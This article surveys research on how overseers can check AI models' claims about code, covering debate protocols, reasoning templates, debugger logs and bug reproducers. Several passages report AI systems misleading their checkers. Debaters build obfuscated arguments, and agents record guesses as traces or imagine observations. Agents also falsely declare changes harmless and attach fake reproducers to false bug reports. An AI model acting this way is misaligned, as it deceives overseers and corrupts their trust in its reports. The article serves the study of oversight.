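A second model can look for the weakest claim and point it out, so the overseer doesn't have to check claims at random. Researchers study this arrangement as AI debate, in which two models argue and a human judges. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how it might work for a large code change. The reviewing model claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding model defends the function by tracing through it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a software library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the company runs a different version of the library, so the judge now only has to look up a version number.

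In theory, a judge can check a long computation by reading very little of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debater who writes out every intermediate value of a computation and an opponent who points to one value that does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads only the opponent's pointer and the few values involved, which is about 23 bits for a computation of a million steps. But the proof gives both debaters unlimited computing power, so the opponent can always find the error.

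*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics problems between people, with human judges. Barnes and Christiano had already made several changes to stop dishonest debaters from being evasive or ambiguous. One was cross-examination, in which the opponent can question a saved copy of a debater that does not know how the debate has gone since. The debater must therefore settle the details in advance or risk contradicting itself. This is close to demanding specific claims, and it helped with ambiguity. But dishonest debaters could still build what Barnes and Christiano call obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments where every step is definite, at least one is wrong, and neither side knows which.

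Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number. A quick test shows that it is a product of smaller primes, but no known method finds those primes in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but saying which would require learning something about the factors. Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would fool a judge, because the judge could see that the honest proof is easier to check. They found the physics arguments much harder to tell apart.

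In their method for constructing such an argument, the debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater argues that this subclaim supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After enough repetitions, a debater with a wrong answer will have relied on many false claims without having to learn which ones were false.

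Something similar could happen in debugging. Suppose a record in a program's memory keeps getting damaged and a model blames the hardware. It lists the 400 functions that can touch the record and says that each one leaves the record intact. Every statement is falsifiable. If the software is at fault, at least one statement is wrong, but finding it means solving the original debugging problem. With one wrong statement, ten random checks would miss it 97.5% of the time. If the hardware is at fault, the report looks the same and every check passes. So ten passed checks favor the hardware explanation by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.03.

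### Replies to the problem

The 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate proposes a method in which the opponent does not have to find the flaw in a claim. One model, Alice, divides the claim into subclaims, and the opponent, Bob, estimates the probability of each. Alice then chooses a subclaim, says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and divides that subclaim in turn. A human judges the last subclaim. Alice earns rewards along the way for correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors.

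In the hardware case, Bob can say that one of the 400 statements is false and that each is equally suspect. To gain from lying, Alice would have to pick a statement for which Bob's 1-in-400 estimate is badly wrong, and she doesn't know where the bug is either. In the formal protocol, she would divide the 400 statements in stages, because Bob's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each stage. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can keep Alice's expected reward low when she lies, using not too much more computation than she does.

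The cost falls on some honest arguments. For Alice to win when she is right, her argument has to be stable, which means that small errors in the subclaims cannot do much to the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion may have at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. The two-thirds majority of papers has a ρ of 4. Clearing 400 functions one at a time has a ρ of 400, so an honest Alice would probably lose with that argument even if the hardware were at fault. (The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the authors have since corrected it.)

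In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a shorter account for a discussion forum, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. They leave open how often such evidence exists and whether a human judge could tell that it is independent. Barnes replied on the forum that the protocol does not solve the examples from 2020, because it excludes any argument that needs every step to be right, and the problem had always been to tell honest arguments of that kind from dishonest ones. Irving agreed that the result should not much change anyone's view of how serious the problem is, and added that the guarantee requires Bob to know what Alice knows, so it would not cover an overseer who uses a weaker model to check a stronger one.

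Li and colleagues have since designed a simpler protocol in which Bob either objects that Alice's argument is too fragile or picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. If Alice's answer is wrong, one run catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d, where d is the number of times the claim is subdivided. With 99 subclaims at each of three levels and a ρ of 4, about 190 runs would give a 95% chance of catching her, while checking everything would mean judging about 970,000 claims. They also prove that no protocol that uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers can do substantially better for the same argument, so it is hard to avoid losing fragile arguments.

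There is little evidence yet on whether models can learn to debate this way. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained small language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to play Alice and Bob on reading-comprehension questions. Bob's estimates did not reliably improve, and Alice's subclaims often had little to do with the claim she was defending. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the rewards and the training method, but models this small may have been too weak for the task. The debates were also too short to test for obfuscated arguments.

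It is also unclear how often such arguments arise when no one is deliberately trying to build them. Barnes thinks it plausible that they are rare in practice, while Irving says most experiments since 2020 have been too weak to detect them.

In debugging, unlike in many debates, an overseer can sometimes test a conclusion without examining the argument for it. If the hardware is damaging the record, moving the program to another machine should stop the damage. If the damage continues there, the original hardware is not the cause, and the overseer has learned this without checking any of the 400 functions. The test works only if the overseer can reproduce the failure.

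## Prompt templates that demand premises and execution traces

An overseer who cannot reproduce a failure can still prompt the model with a template that requires it to write down each fact it relies on and each result it predicts before giving a verdict. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, call this semi-formal reasoning. The entries are ordinary sentences, so proof-checking software cannot verify them, but the overseer can see when a step is missing.

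In their main experiment, Ugare and Chandra had an agent decide whether two patches for the same bug would produce the same test results. The agent could read every file in the project but could not run the project's code or tests. Ugare and Chandra scored its verdicts against real test runs.

### The template, field by field

One pair of patches came from Django, the web framework. Each patch was meant to make Django print the last two digits of a year before 1000, such as 76 for the year 476. Patch 1 called a function named `format()` to write the year with four digits, then kept the last two. Patch 2 divided the year by 100 and printed the remainder. Given a plain prompt that put no constraints on its reasoning, the agent decided that both patches print 76.

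That would be right if `format()` were Python's built-in function, but the Django file defines its own `format()` at line 340, which Python uses instead. Django's version takes a date. Patch 1 passes it the number 476, which has no day or month, so the program stops with an error. With the template, the agent looked up the definition and gave the right verdict.

| Field | What the agent must write | In the Django case |
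|---|---|---|
| Definitions | What "equivalent" means: every existing test gives the same result with either patch | The same for every pair |
| Premises | What each patch changes and what the tests check | Patch 1 uses `format()`; patch 2 uses a remainder |
| Test analysis | For each test, "pass" or "fail" with each patch, and a trace of the code that leads to that result | The test for years before 1000 fails with patch 1 and passes with patch 2 |
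| Counterexample | A test that separates the patches, or the reason none exists | That same test, because `format()` receives a number instead of a date |
| Conclusion | The verdict that follows from the definition | Not equivalent |

The test analysis contains the falsifiable claims, since a single run could refute "this test will fail with patch 1". The definition keeps an agent from defending a wrong "yes" by arguing that the two patches have the same purpose. A "no" is also easier for an overseer to confirm than a "yes", because it comes with one test to run, while a "yes" means that no test in the collection gives different results for the two patches.

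Ugare and Chandra's bug-finding version of the template resembles Zeller's debugging log. Before opening a file, the agent writes down what it expects to find there and why. Afterwards it records what it saw, with line numbers, and marks the hypothesis as confirmed, refuted or refined. In one Java bug, a method called itself until the program crashed. The agent with the plain prompt blamed that method, while the agent with the template traced the data back to the defect, an earlier line that had overwritten a safe entry in a lookup table with one that pointed to itself.

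### What the template improved

The results below are for two models from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Task | Model | Plain prompt | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two patches (170 hard pairs) | Opus 4.5 | 78.2% | 88.8% |
| Comparing an agent's patch with the developers' fix (200 patches) | Opus 4.5 | 87.0% | 93.0% |
| | Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 91.5% |
| Finding the faulty lines (43 bugs in smaller programs) | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 72.1% |
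| Finding the faulty lines (90 bugs) | Opus 4.5 | 43.3% | 47.8% |
| | Sonnet 4.5 | 31.1% | 30.0% |
| Answering questions about code (15 questions) | Opus 4.5 | 78.3% | 87.0% |
| | Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2% | 84.8% |

The percentages for the 170 pairs correspond to 100 equivalent pairs and 70 non-equivalent ones. With the template, the number of equivalent pairs the agent judged correctly rose from 78 to 93, but the number of non-equivalent pairs rose only from 55 to 58. Most of the gain therefore came from fewer false alarms. Before accepting a patch, an overseer most needs to catch hidden differences like the one the template exposed in the Django case, but such catches were a small part of the gain.

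The gains in finding faults come from a handful of bugs. An answer counted as correct if the agent's top five guesses covered every place the developers had changed. On the larger sample, Opus 4.5 found 43 bugs with the template, up from 39, and Sonnet 4.5 found one fewer than before. Sonnet 4.5 gained almost nothing on the code questions either. Ugare and Chandra suggest that a template may add less when the model already does well without it. That could explain Sonnet 4.5's result on the code questions, where it started ahead of Opus 4.5, but not its result on fault-finding, where it started well behind.

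### Traces that the agent did not follow

A model can fill in a template's trace field without following the code. Ugare and Chandra examined the errors that Opus 4.5 still made on the 200 patches and found that it sometimes recorded an assumption about what a function did as a trace. When the source code of an outside library was missing, it guessed the library's behaviour from its function names. It also identified some real differences between patches but wrongly dismissed them as irrelevant to the tests.

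A careful trace can also stop too soon. In one case, the agent had to determine whether a program needed a certain check for an empty folder name. It traced five functions, found a real case in which the name could be empty, and answered confidently that the check was necessary. It had missed that later code already handled the case. The agent made this mistake even though the template includes a field for the evidence that would exist if the opposite answer were true.

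These examples come from wrong verdicts. Ugare and Chandra scored only the verdicts because judging each trace would have required experts. An agent that reached the right verdict through a false trace therefore counted as correct. The experiment shows that the template led to better verdicts, but not how many of the specific claims in the completed templates were true.

### Better steps, or just more of them

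On the 170 pairs, the agent took an average of 10 steps with the plain prompt and 28 with the template. On the 200 patches, Opus 4.5 went from 20 steps to 38. Every agent could take up to 100 steps, so those with the plain prompt stopped early by choice. The template may therefore help because it makes the agent commit to specific claims, or only because it keeps the agent working longer. Nobody appears to have published a comparison that makes the agent take as many steps with the plain prompt as with the template.

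Some of Ugare and Chandra's other results suggest that extra steps are not enough. On the 200 patches, Opus 4.5 was right 87.5% of the time when it saw the changed files and answered in a single step, and 87.0% of the time when it had about 20 steps to explore the project and no template. Sonnet 4.5 gained 2.5 points from the same exploration. The template also helped Opus 4.5 find faults when it saw all the code at once and had only one step, raising its score from 55.6% to 63.9%. But that is a difference of three bugs (20 versus 23 out of 36), and an answer that fills in a template is probably longer than one that doesn't.

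Evidence from outside debugging is mixed. *ReasonLab* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions and found that allowing them to reason for eight times as long added only 0.5 to 2.1 percentage points. But the models hardly used the extra allowance, so this is weak evidence about the effect of making them work longer. *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) has a better control. It trained a small model on reasoning that included a short summary of each step's outcome, and the model's scores rose by 3.66%. Scores still rose by 1.69% when blanks of the same length replaced the summaries, so nearly half the gain did not depend on the summaries' content. However, this experiment tested training, not prompting.

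A later test of the template itself found much less benefit. In *Agentic Interpretation*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four models to predict whether a patch would pass its tests. The models had the same tools and a limit of 60 turns, with or without the template. On 128 patches from one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 was right 69.5% of the time with the plain prompt and 68.8% with the template. On 200 patches from a harder benchmark, the figures were 65.5% and 69.0%. The other three models' accuracy changed by no more than about three percentage points in either direction.

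Each of these figures comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. The task was also harder than Ugare and Chandra's, because the agents did not see the developers' fix. A template for comparing two patches may help mainly when there is a correct one to compare with. Still, the later test gives no reason to expect the template to add six to ten points wherever an overseer uses it.

Templates may also make models less accurate. According to *The Format Tax* (2026), most open-weight models reason less accurately when they must produce structured output, such as the data formats that programs exchange, while recent closed models show almost no loss. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found a loss of 5.3 points on hard competition mathematics even in Claude Opus 4.7, compared with a prose prompt that contained the same information. Letting the model reason freely and fill in the structure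 afterwards recovers most of the lost accuracy. In debugging, however, that would defeat the template's purpose, which is to make the model gather evidence before it reaches a conclusion.

### Whether a model can check its own answer

A template asks the model to find the weak points in its own reasoning without giving it any new information. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) tried this on questions of fact in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to check its facts, answers them, and then revises the draft. The researchers used Llama 65B, which is now very old.

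In short biographies, the share of correct facts rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. The number of correct facts therefore stayed at about nine, while false ones fell from about seven to between three and four. When the model had to list people of a given profession born in a given city, the false names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the correct ones also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. Some of the improvement came from giving shorter answers.

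The model did better when it answered its own questions without seeing the draft, because otherwise it tended to repeat the draft's mistakes. Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions, since the model tended to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question suggested. For the Django patches, these results would favour asking "What does `format()` expect?" in a fresh conversation over asking "Does `format()` accept a number?" in the old one. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) adapts the method to generated code, with questions about how the code behaves. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) trains models to verify their facts. It reports that these models lose few correct answers, whereas the methods it compares against reduce errors mainly by abstaining.

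Jie Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found that whether reconsidering helps depends on the task. They asked five models to answer a question, reconsider, and answer again. One task was to set each of a group of variables to true or false so that a long list of conditions held. A solution is hard to find but easy to check, and the second attempt removed about two-thirds of the errors. No model changed a correct answer to a wrong one in more than 2.1% of cases.

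When Stav and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 attempt multiple-choice reasoning puzzles a second time, it changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell slightly. The second attempt helped more on kinds of puzzle whose answers were easier to check. This fits the case for falsifiable claims, because a model that has written "this test will fail at line 340" has something definite to check. But the study did not test code, and a second attempt takes extra work.

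When a model has misunderstood a bug, its review of the patch is likely to repeat the misunderstanding. *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) describes a way to avoid this. A model infers from the patch, without seeing the bug report, what problem the patch would solve. The system then compares that problem with the one in the report and tells the agent where they differ. With both models tested, this method fixed more bugs than ordinary self-review that used a similar amount of computation, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain in these tests.

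### Rival causes

Agents that settle on the wrong part of a program seldom recover, so it might be better for a prompt to demand several explanations. *FVDebug* (Bai, Bany Hamad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for computer chips. Engineers use software to search for any sequence of signals that would break a design rule, and when it finds one, someone has to work out why the design allows it. FVDebug first builds a graph of causes, in which each point records a signal, a time and the signal's value. For example, "ready_add@5=0" means that the signal ready_add was 0 at the fifth tick of the chip's clock.

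For every point on the graph, the model must argue both that the signal is suspicious and that it is not. The system then starts a separate hypothesis from each suspicious signal. At each step, the model chooses the neighbouring signal that would best support or refute the hypothesis and updates its confidence.

Bai and colleagues tested the system on 38 hardware failures, both whole and with one part removed at a time. Another model scored the best explanation in each case by comparing it with the known cause. The full system scored 0.956 out of 1. Without hypothesis exploration it scored 0.795, close to the 0.783 from a plain request to the same model. Hypothesis exploration also made the system much better at ranking its explanations. Without it, the ranking was slightly worse than random, so an overseer who read only the first explanation would often have missed the best one.

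Arguing both sides barely changed the explanations, which scored 0.953 without it, but the number of failures the system fixed on its first attempt rose from 24 to 27. Following up many hypotheses takes many more requests to the model than listing suspicious signals, so comparing the two methods does not separate the effect of having rival hypotheses from the effect of the extra work.

### Questions about altered programs

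An overseer can also test an explanation by checking whether the model contradicts itself. In *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026) collected 1,756 explanations from three repair systems, and human reviewers found 69.3% of them incorrect. The rate ranged from 57.1% for a system built on GPT-4o to 87.5% for one built on CodeLlama 13B. Both models are old, and current ones probably do better.

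The MetaReJ method rewrites the faulty program into some versions that look different but contain the same bug, and others that contain a different bug. The model explains how to fix each version, and MetaReJ then asks it whether that explanation also applies to the original program. The answer should be yes if the bug is the same and no if it is different. MetaReJ flags the original explanation as incorrect when more than half of the answers are wrong.

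In one case, a Java function returned a piece of text without checking that the text existed. A repair system produced a patch that passed all the available tests and an explanation that described returning the text as the mistake. MetaReJ then rearranged the function without changing the bug. The system classified its explanation for the rearranged version as not applying to the original, but classified an explanation for a different bug as applying.

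SelfCheckGPT, an older method, asks the model the original question several times and looks for disagreement, while MetaReJ asks questions whose right answers are known in advance. On the CodeLlama system, SelfCheckGPT used 13.9 million tokens (the units of text that models read and write) and MetaReJ used 14.4 million. SelfCheckGPT flagged 38% of the incorrect explanations and 32% of the correct ones, so its flags barely distinguished the two. MetaReJ distinguished them much better, flagging 72% of the incorrect explanations and 23% of the correct ones.

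An explanation that passes is still not safe to accept. At these rates, about 72% of the explanations that passed from the CodeLlama system would be incorrect, because so many were incorrect to begin with. For the GPT-4o system, where MetaReJ caught only half of the incorrect explanations, it would be about 42%. MetaReJ can also fail when a model consistently defends the same mistake, as a model with a settled misunderstanding is likely to do.

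### Simulating the program

Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution*, describe DeskCheck, a system that requires a model to pick an input, write down the output it expects, and follow the code step by step in words. They named it after the way programmers often checked code when computers were expensive to use, by working through it on paper with sample values. The model must trace the code this way when it looks for the bug, after it writes a patch, and when it compares the patch with each requirement in the bug report. Before writing tests, it must also state the inputs and expected outputs that the tests will use.

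The simulation can help where a real test is difficult to set up. One task called for a function that raises an error when a program's main process calls it. An ordinary agent wrote a patch with the wrong condition, spent 14 steps failing to set up a test with several processes, and submitted the patch untested. DeskCheck began with the same patch, simulated a call from the main process, found that no error would occur, and corrected the condition.

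Liu and colleagues compared DeskCheck with ordinary agents on 731 programming tasks.

| Model | Ordinary agent | DeskCheck | Change in tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 54.7% | 65.3% | +6% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 53.1% | 59.4% | −14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.8% | 51.2% | +15% |

Greater effort probably does not explain gains this large, especially for GPT-5.6-Luna, which solved more tasks with fewer tokens. More attempts did not close the gap either. When the ordinary agents got two more tries at each of the 220 cases that only DeskCheck had solved, they solved 37.

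DeskCheck also divides the work among several specialized agents, so Liu and colleagues checked whether that was responsible. On 100 tasks, a version with the same division of work but no simulation solved 53%, the same as the ordinary agent. Adding simulation to the search for the bug, the repair and the comparison with the requirements brought the figure to 61%. Requiring the model to state inputs and expected outputs before writing its tests brought it to 68%. DeskCheck really runs those tests, so the last gain does not come from reasoning alone. But every version ran tests of its own, and the only change was that the model had to commit to its predictions first. (Seven tasks out of 100 is a small difference, and part of the benefit may come from a wider choice of inputs.)

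The simulations were sometimes wrong. While comparing patches with requirements, DeskCheck reported a violation in 804 cases. In 262 of them, a later step dismissed the report as a false alarm, and 126 of those tasks were eventually solved. Liu and colleagues leave checking whether the simulated steps match what the programs do to future work. As with semi-formal reasoning, better results do not show that the written traces are accurate.

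### Software that decides what counts as evidence

Requesting evidence in a prompt leaves the model to judge whether it has supplied any. He and colleagues, who retested the semi-formal template, move that judgment to the software that connects the model to its tools. In their system, AGINT, the model proposes entries for a permanent record, and the software accepts or refuses each one. An entry with only prose is graded "filled", and one that points to an existing file and line is graded "cited". For the highest grade, "witnessed", the software must itself run the program and observe the event.

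The model cannot give a verdict until the necessary entries have high enough grades. If the model has recorded that a test will fail, the software does not let it accept the patch. To accept a patch, the model must also have written the strongest case for rejecting it and accounted for any tests it did not trace.

He and colleagues found that AGINT helped weaker models most. On the 128 patches, GLM-5, an open-weight model, was right 63.0% of the time with AGINT, compared with 54.7% with the plain prompt. It had accepted nearly everything with both the plain prompt and the template, and most of its improvement came from rejecting more bad patches. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 69.5% to 70.8%, too small a change to count as an effect. AGINT's score did not change when the researchers limited it to the number of turns the plain-prompt agent had used, so extra turns do not explain its gain in judging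 patches.

Another test put the unchanged semi-formal template inside AGINT's software, which stored the entries and kept showing the model what was still missing. The agent scored 1 if the faulty lines came first in its list of suspects, 1/2 if they came second, and so on. GLM-5 averaged 0.323 with the plain prompt and 0.240 with the template as an ordinary prompt. With the same template inside the software, it averaged 0.600, close to the 0.665 it averaged with AGINT's own template and rules. For finding faults, the template's wording mattered much less than having software outside the model track the entries.

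The stored record alone helped little in judging patches, and more of the gain came from AGINT's template and its rules for verdicts. Under those rules, "cited" means only that the line exists, so a model could correctly cite line 212 of the billing job and still be wrong about what that line does. Only the "witnessed" grade depends on what the program actually did.

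## Running the test: debugger experiments and bug reproducers

In AutoSD, a system Kang and colleagues built in 2023, a model keeps Zeller's debugging log, but a real debugger supplies one of the entries. A debugger is a program that can pause another program at a chosen line, called a breakpoint, and show the values that program holds at that moment. The model writes every other entry, including the verdict on its own hypothesis, but it cannot control what the debugger shows.

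### From hypothesis to patch

The model receives a faulty function, a test that fails because of it, the error message, and a bug report if there is one. It then follows these steps.

| Step | Who supplies it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Model | What is wrong, and where |
| Prediction | Model | What the experiment will show if the hypothesis is right |
| Experiment | Model | A command to pause at a line and print a value, or to edit the code and rerun the failing test |
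| Observation | Debugger or test run | The value, the error message, or a note that no error occurred |
| Conclusion | Model | Supported, rejected or undecided, and whether debugging is finished |
| Patch | Model | A corrected version of the whole function |

Unless the model's output marks debugging as finished, AutoSD starts again with a new hypothesis. After three rounds, it deletes the rejected hypotheses from the prompt and prompts the model for a patch anyway. It deletes them because the model wrote better patches without them.

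The two kinds of experiment test different things. For one Java bug, the model's hypothesis was that the program went wrong when it reached an END_OBJECT marker. It used the debugger to check the current marker, which was END_OBJECT. This showed that the program was in the hypothesized state, but not that this state caused the failure. In the next round, the model looked for a change in behaviour that would make the failing test pass. It then combined the two results to write the same patch as the developers.

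### Real and imagined observations

Kang and colleagues tested how much the debugger mattered by removing it and having the model write the observations too. They used 200 small Python programs, each with one planted defect. Runs with real observations produced a plausible patch 73% of the time, compared with 63% for runs with imagined ones.

The model's signal that it had finished changed even more. Runs that the model marked as finished were 12.4 percentage points more likely than other runs to yield a plausible patch with real observations, but 11 points less likely with imagined ones. A model that writes its own observations can always make them agree with its hypothesis, so one would expect the signal to become uninformative, but it is less clear why finished runs did worse than the others.

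Real observations did not help AutoSD fix many more bugs than the same model without the log. With ten tries at each bug, AutoSD correctly fixed 376 in total and the plain model fixed 374, but AutoSD took 4.66 times as long. AutoSD fixed 187 of the 200 planted defects, and the plain model fixed 177. On two collections of real Java bugs, AutoSD fixed 76 and 113, and the plain model fixed 87 and 110. AutoSD did worst on a compiler with deeply nested data structures, where the model often misjudged whether the observed values fitted its hypothesis. Removing the bug report lowered AutoSD's performance by 39%, far more than removing the log did.

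The extra time gives the overseer a record of real values and a somewhat useful signal of confidence. Among bugs with a plausible patch, AutoSD had correctly fixed 89% when the model indicated that it was finished and 82% when it did not. So even when the model treated its experiments as conclusive, about one bug in nine had only incorrect patches that passed the tests.

Some predictions were never tested. Kang and colleagues examined 25 cases in which the model had rejected every one of its hypotheses. In 13, it had set breakpoints on lines that the program never reached, so the debugger showed nothing. An unreached breakpoint is still some evidence, because a line that never runs is rarely the one that causes the bug. In two more cases the command was invalid, and in another two the model asked for several values when AutoSD could return only one, which led the model to reject hypotheses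 wrongly. An overseer who sees "rejected" in such a log needs to check whether the experiment ran.

### Twenty people judging patches

Kang and colleagues also tested whether AutoSD's log helps people tell correct patches from incorrect ones. They recruited eight undergraduates, six graduate students and six professional developers. Each person reviewed six patches, four correct and two incorrect, all of which made the failing test pass. For three of these patches, chosen at random, the reviewer could also read the log. It showed supported hypotheses in green, rejected ones in red and undecided ones in yellow.

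The two sets of patches covered 12 bugs, six real and six planted. Reviewers with the log were more accurate on seven bugs, including five of the six real ones, and less accurate on two. The effect on accuracy was statistically significant (p < 0.05), and reviewing took about as long with the log as without it. But only ten people judged each bug, about half of them with the log, so one or two people could change the result for any single bug.

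Accuracy fell on two bugs, for different reasons. On one, a real bug, the log made reviewers more cautious, and they said they needed more information to decide. On the other, a planted bug, the reviewers who got it wrong had accepted AutoSD's reasoning without much scrutiny. The observations in that log came from real runs, but the reasoning around them still misled people.

A log of failed debugging could also help reviewers. In another case the model guessed that the program added items to a list in the wrong order, and set a breakpoint on a line that never ran. It then began to suggest that the test was wrong instead of trying another line. Its patch passed the test but was incorrect. Reviewers who saw this log judged the patch more accurately than those who had not, though only 16% of them found the log helpful. They could see that none of the model's hypotheses had been confirmed, which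 a summary written afterwards might have left out.

80% of participants said that the real values increased their trust in the explanation, and 70% considered explanations important in a repair tool. Ten of the 14 students missed the log when they did not have it. Only one of the six professionals was satisfied with AutoSD. The professionals found the logs too wordy and too loosely connected to what the software was supposed to do. They said that without that connection, they would have to verify each explanation rigorously and would still gain little from it.

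The study compared having AutoSD's log with having no explanation, so it doesn't show whether a log of predictions and observed values works better for an overseer than an ordinary paragraph about the bug.

### Whether stating the hypothesis helps

A later experiment separated the effect of stating a hypothesis from the effect of feedback. Straubinger and colleagues asked a model to write tests that expose small artificial defects, and compared two methods on 7,380 of them. In the first, the model wrote a test, got the result of running it, and tried again, up to ten times. In the second, it also had to state a hypothesis, run an experiment and draw a conclusion before writing the test.

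Both methods produced test suites that caught about 80% of the defects, while a single attempt without feedback caught about 60%. Stating hypotheses raised the cost from $37 to between $52 and $59 and delayed the first successful test by about one round. For this task, most of the improvement evidently came from seeing the results of real runs.

The model also made more false claims when it had to state hypotheses. It could declare a change to the program harmless, meaning that the change didn't affect the program's behaviour and no test could expose it. It did this for more than 15% of the changes when it had to state hypotheses, but for only a few when it simply retried. Straubinger and colleagues examined 122 of the changes that at least one method had declared harmless and no generated test had exposed, and simple tests exposed 98 of them. They estimate that only about 146 of the 2,427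 changes declared harmless really were. When the model simply retried, it mostly failed to expose the same changes, but it didn't declare them harmless.

The model was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and its task was to expose a known change rather than diagnose an unknown bug. DeskCheck provides contrary evidence from newer models, which gained from stating expected outputs before writing tests.

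### Reproducers, real and fake

AutoSD needs a failing test to start. An AI system that looks for bugs by reading code has none, and its report remains a hypothesis until someone triggers the fault. A reproducer, or proof of concept, is a script or input that triggers the fault. In *ANYPoC*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can write reproducers that an overseer can rely on.

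In one study, two ordinary coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, each received 192 bug reports, half true and half false, about seven large programs, including the browsers Chromium and Firefox. For each report, the agent had to supply a working reproducer or say that it could not. Claude Code supplied a purported reproducer for 92 of the 96 false reports, and Codex did so for 82.

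Zhao and colleagues ruled out three kinds of fake reproducer. Some were stand-alone programs that imitated the faulty behaviour without running the software in question. Others called internal functions directly, fed them invalid data or depended on an unrealistic setup. The rest failed with an error unrelated to the reported bug.

They blame training, which rewards models for output that looks successful, though they did not test that explanation. The task also makes faking much easier than honest work. Triggering a real browser bug can take a special build, several cooperating processes and many rounds of debugging, while a short program that imitates the bug takes almost no effort. A debugger session is even easier to fake, because it is only text. AutoSD's model readily wrote such text when it had no debugger.

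### A separate checker

Zhao and colleagues' system, AnyPoC, divides the work among three agents. The first, the analyser, checks the report's facts against the code and documentation. One false report said that Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code, copied zero bytes from an empty address, and that Rust leaves the result undefined. The analyser found the copy where the report had placed it. It then compared two versions of the Rust documentation, found that the rule had changed, and rejected the report.

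If the report survives, the generator writes a reproducer, runs it and revises it until the fault appears. It then gets a second prompt to run the finished version again and save the logs, because generators sometimes stopped before running anything properly. The generator may also give up.

The checker then receives the report, the reproducer and the logs, but none of the generator's reasoning. It writes down what signal would show that the bug had occurred, copies the reproducer into a clean workspace, runs it and looks for the signal. It is told to trust its own run over the generator's logs. One reported bug was that a program squeezed a 64-bit number into 32 bits. The checker decided that a real overflow would trigger a particular warning, ran the reproducer in several settings without seeing that warning, and rejected the reproducer. The checker also rejects reproducers that depend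 on conditions no real user or attacker could bring about.

| Result | Claude Code | AnyPoC, same model | Codex | AnyPoC, same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 true reports: valid reproducer | 43 | 62 | 47 | 61 |
| 96 true reports: invalid reproducer | 51 | 6 | 40 | 2 |
| 96 true reports: none | 2 | 28 | 9 | 33 |
| 96 false reports: invalid reproducer | 92 | 14 | 82 | 4 |
| 96 false reports: none | 4 | 82 | 14 | 92 |

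Across the two models, AnyPoC produced 37% more valid reproducers and rejected 9.7 times as many false reports. This comparison favours AnyPoC, because half of the reports came from its own search for bugs, and it had already rejected the false ones in that half once. On reports filed by other people, it produced 22% more valid reproducers and rejected 7.9 times as many false reports.

These counts show how much an overseer learns from receiving a reproducer without running it. Claude Code supplied one for 94 of the true reports and 92 of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.02, so its reproducers were almost no evidence that the bug was real. For AnyPoC, the ratio was about 5 with Claude's model and 16 with Codex's. Those ratios are much higher, but true reports may be very rare. In the first part of the search for bugs, only 48 of 1,214 reports were true. At that rate, a reproducer from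 AnyPoC would raise the probability that a report is true from 4% to between 17% and 39%, so a person would still have to look at it.

Zhao and colleagues did not run AnyPoC without the checker, but they counted which agent rejected each false report. On average, the analyser rejected 72% of the false reports that AnyPoC caught, the generator 21% and the checker 7.5%. The analyser therefore rejected most of them by reading the code and documentation, before anyone ran a reproducer. The checker's share is small because only 15 or 16 false reports got past the other two agents. It rejected between six and seven of these, or about two in five, and AnyPoC output the rest with a fake reproducer attached.

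AnyPoC also failed to produce a reproducer for about a third of the true reports. A failed attempt therefore lowers the odds that a report is true to roughly a third of what they were, but doesn't refute it. An overseer who ignores every report without a working reproducer will miss real bugs, probably including many that depend on rare timing.

AnyPoC cost about twice as much per report as an ordinary agent ($5.02 versus $2.42 with Claude's model). For the same money, two runs of Claude Code produced valid reproducers for 56 true reports, compared with 62 for AnyPoC, and left people 366 reproducers to examine instead of 82.

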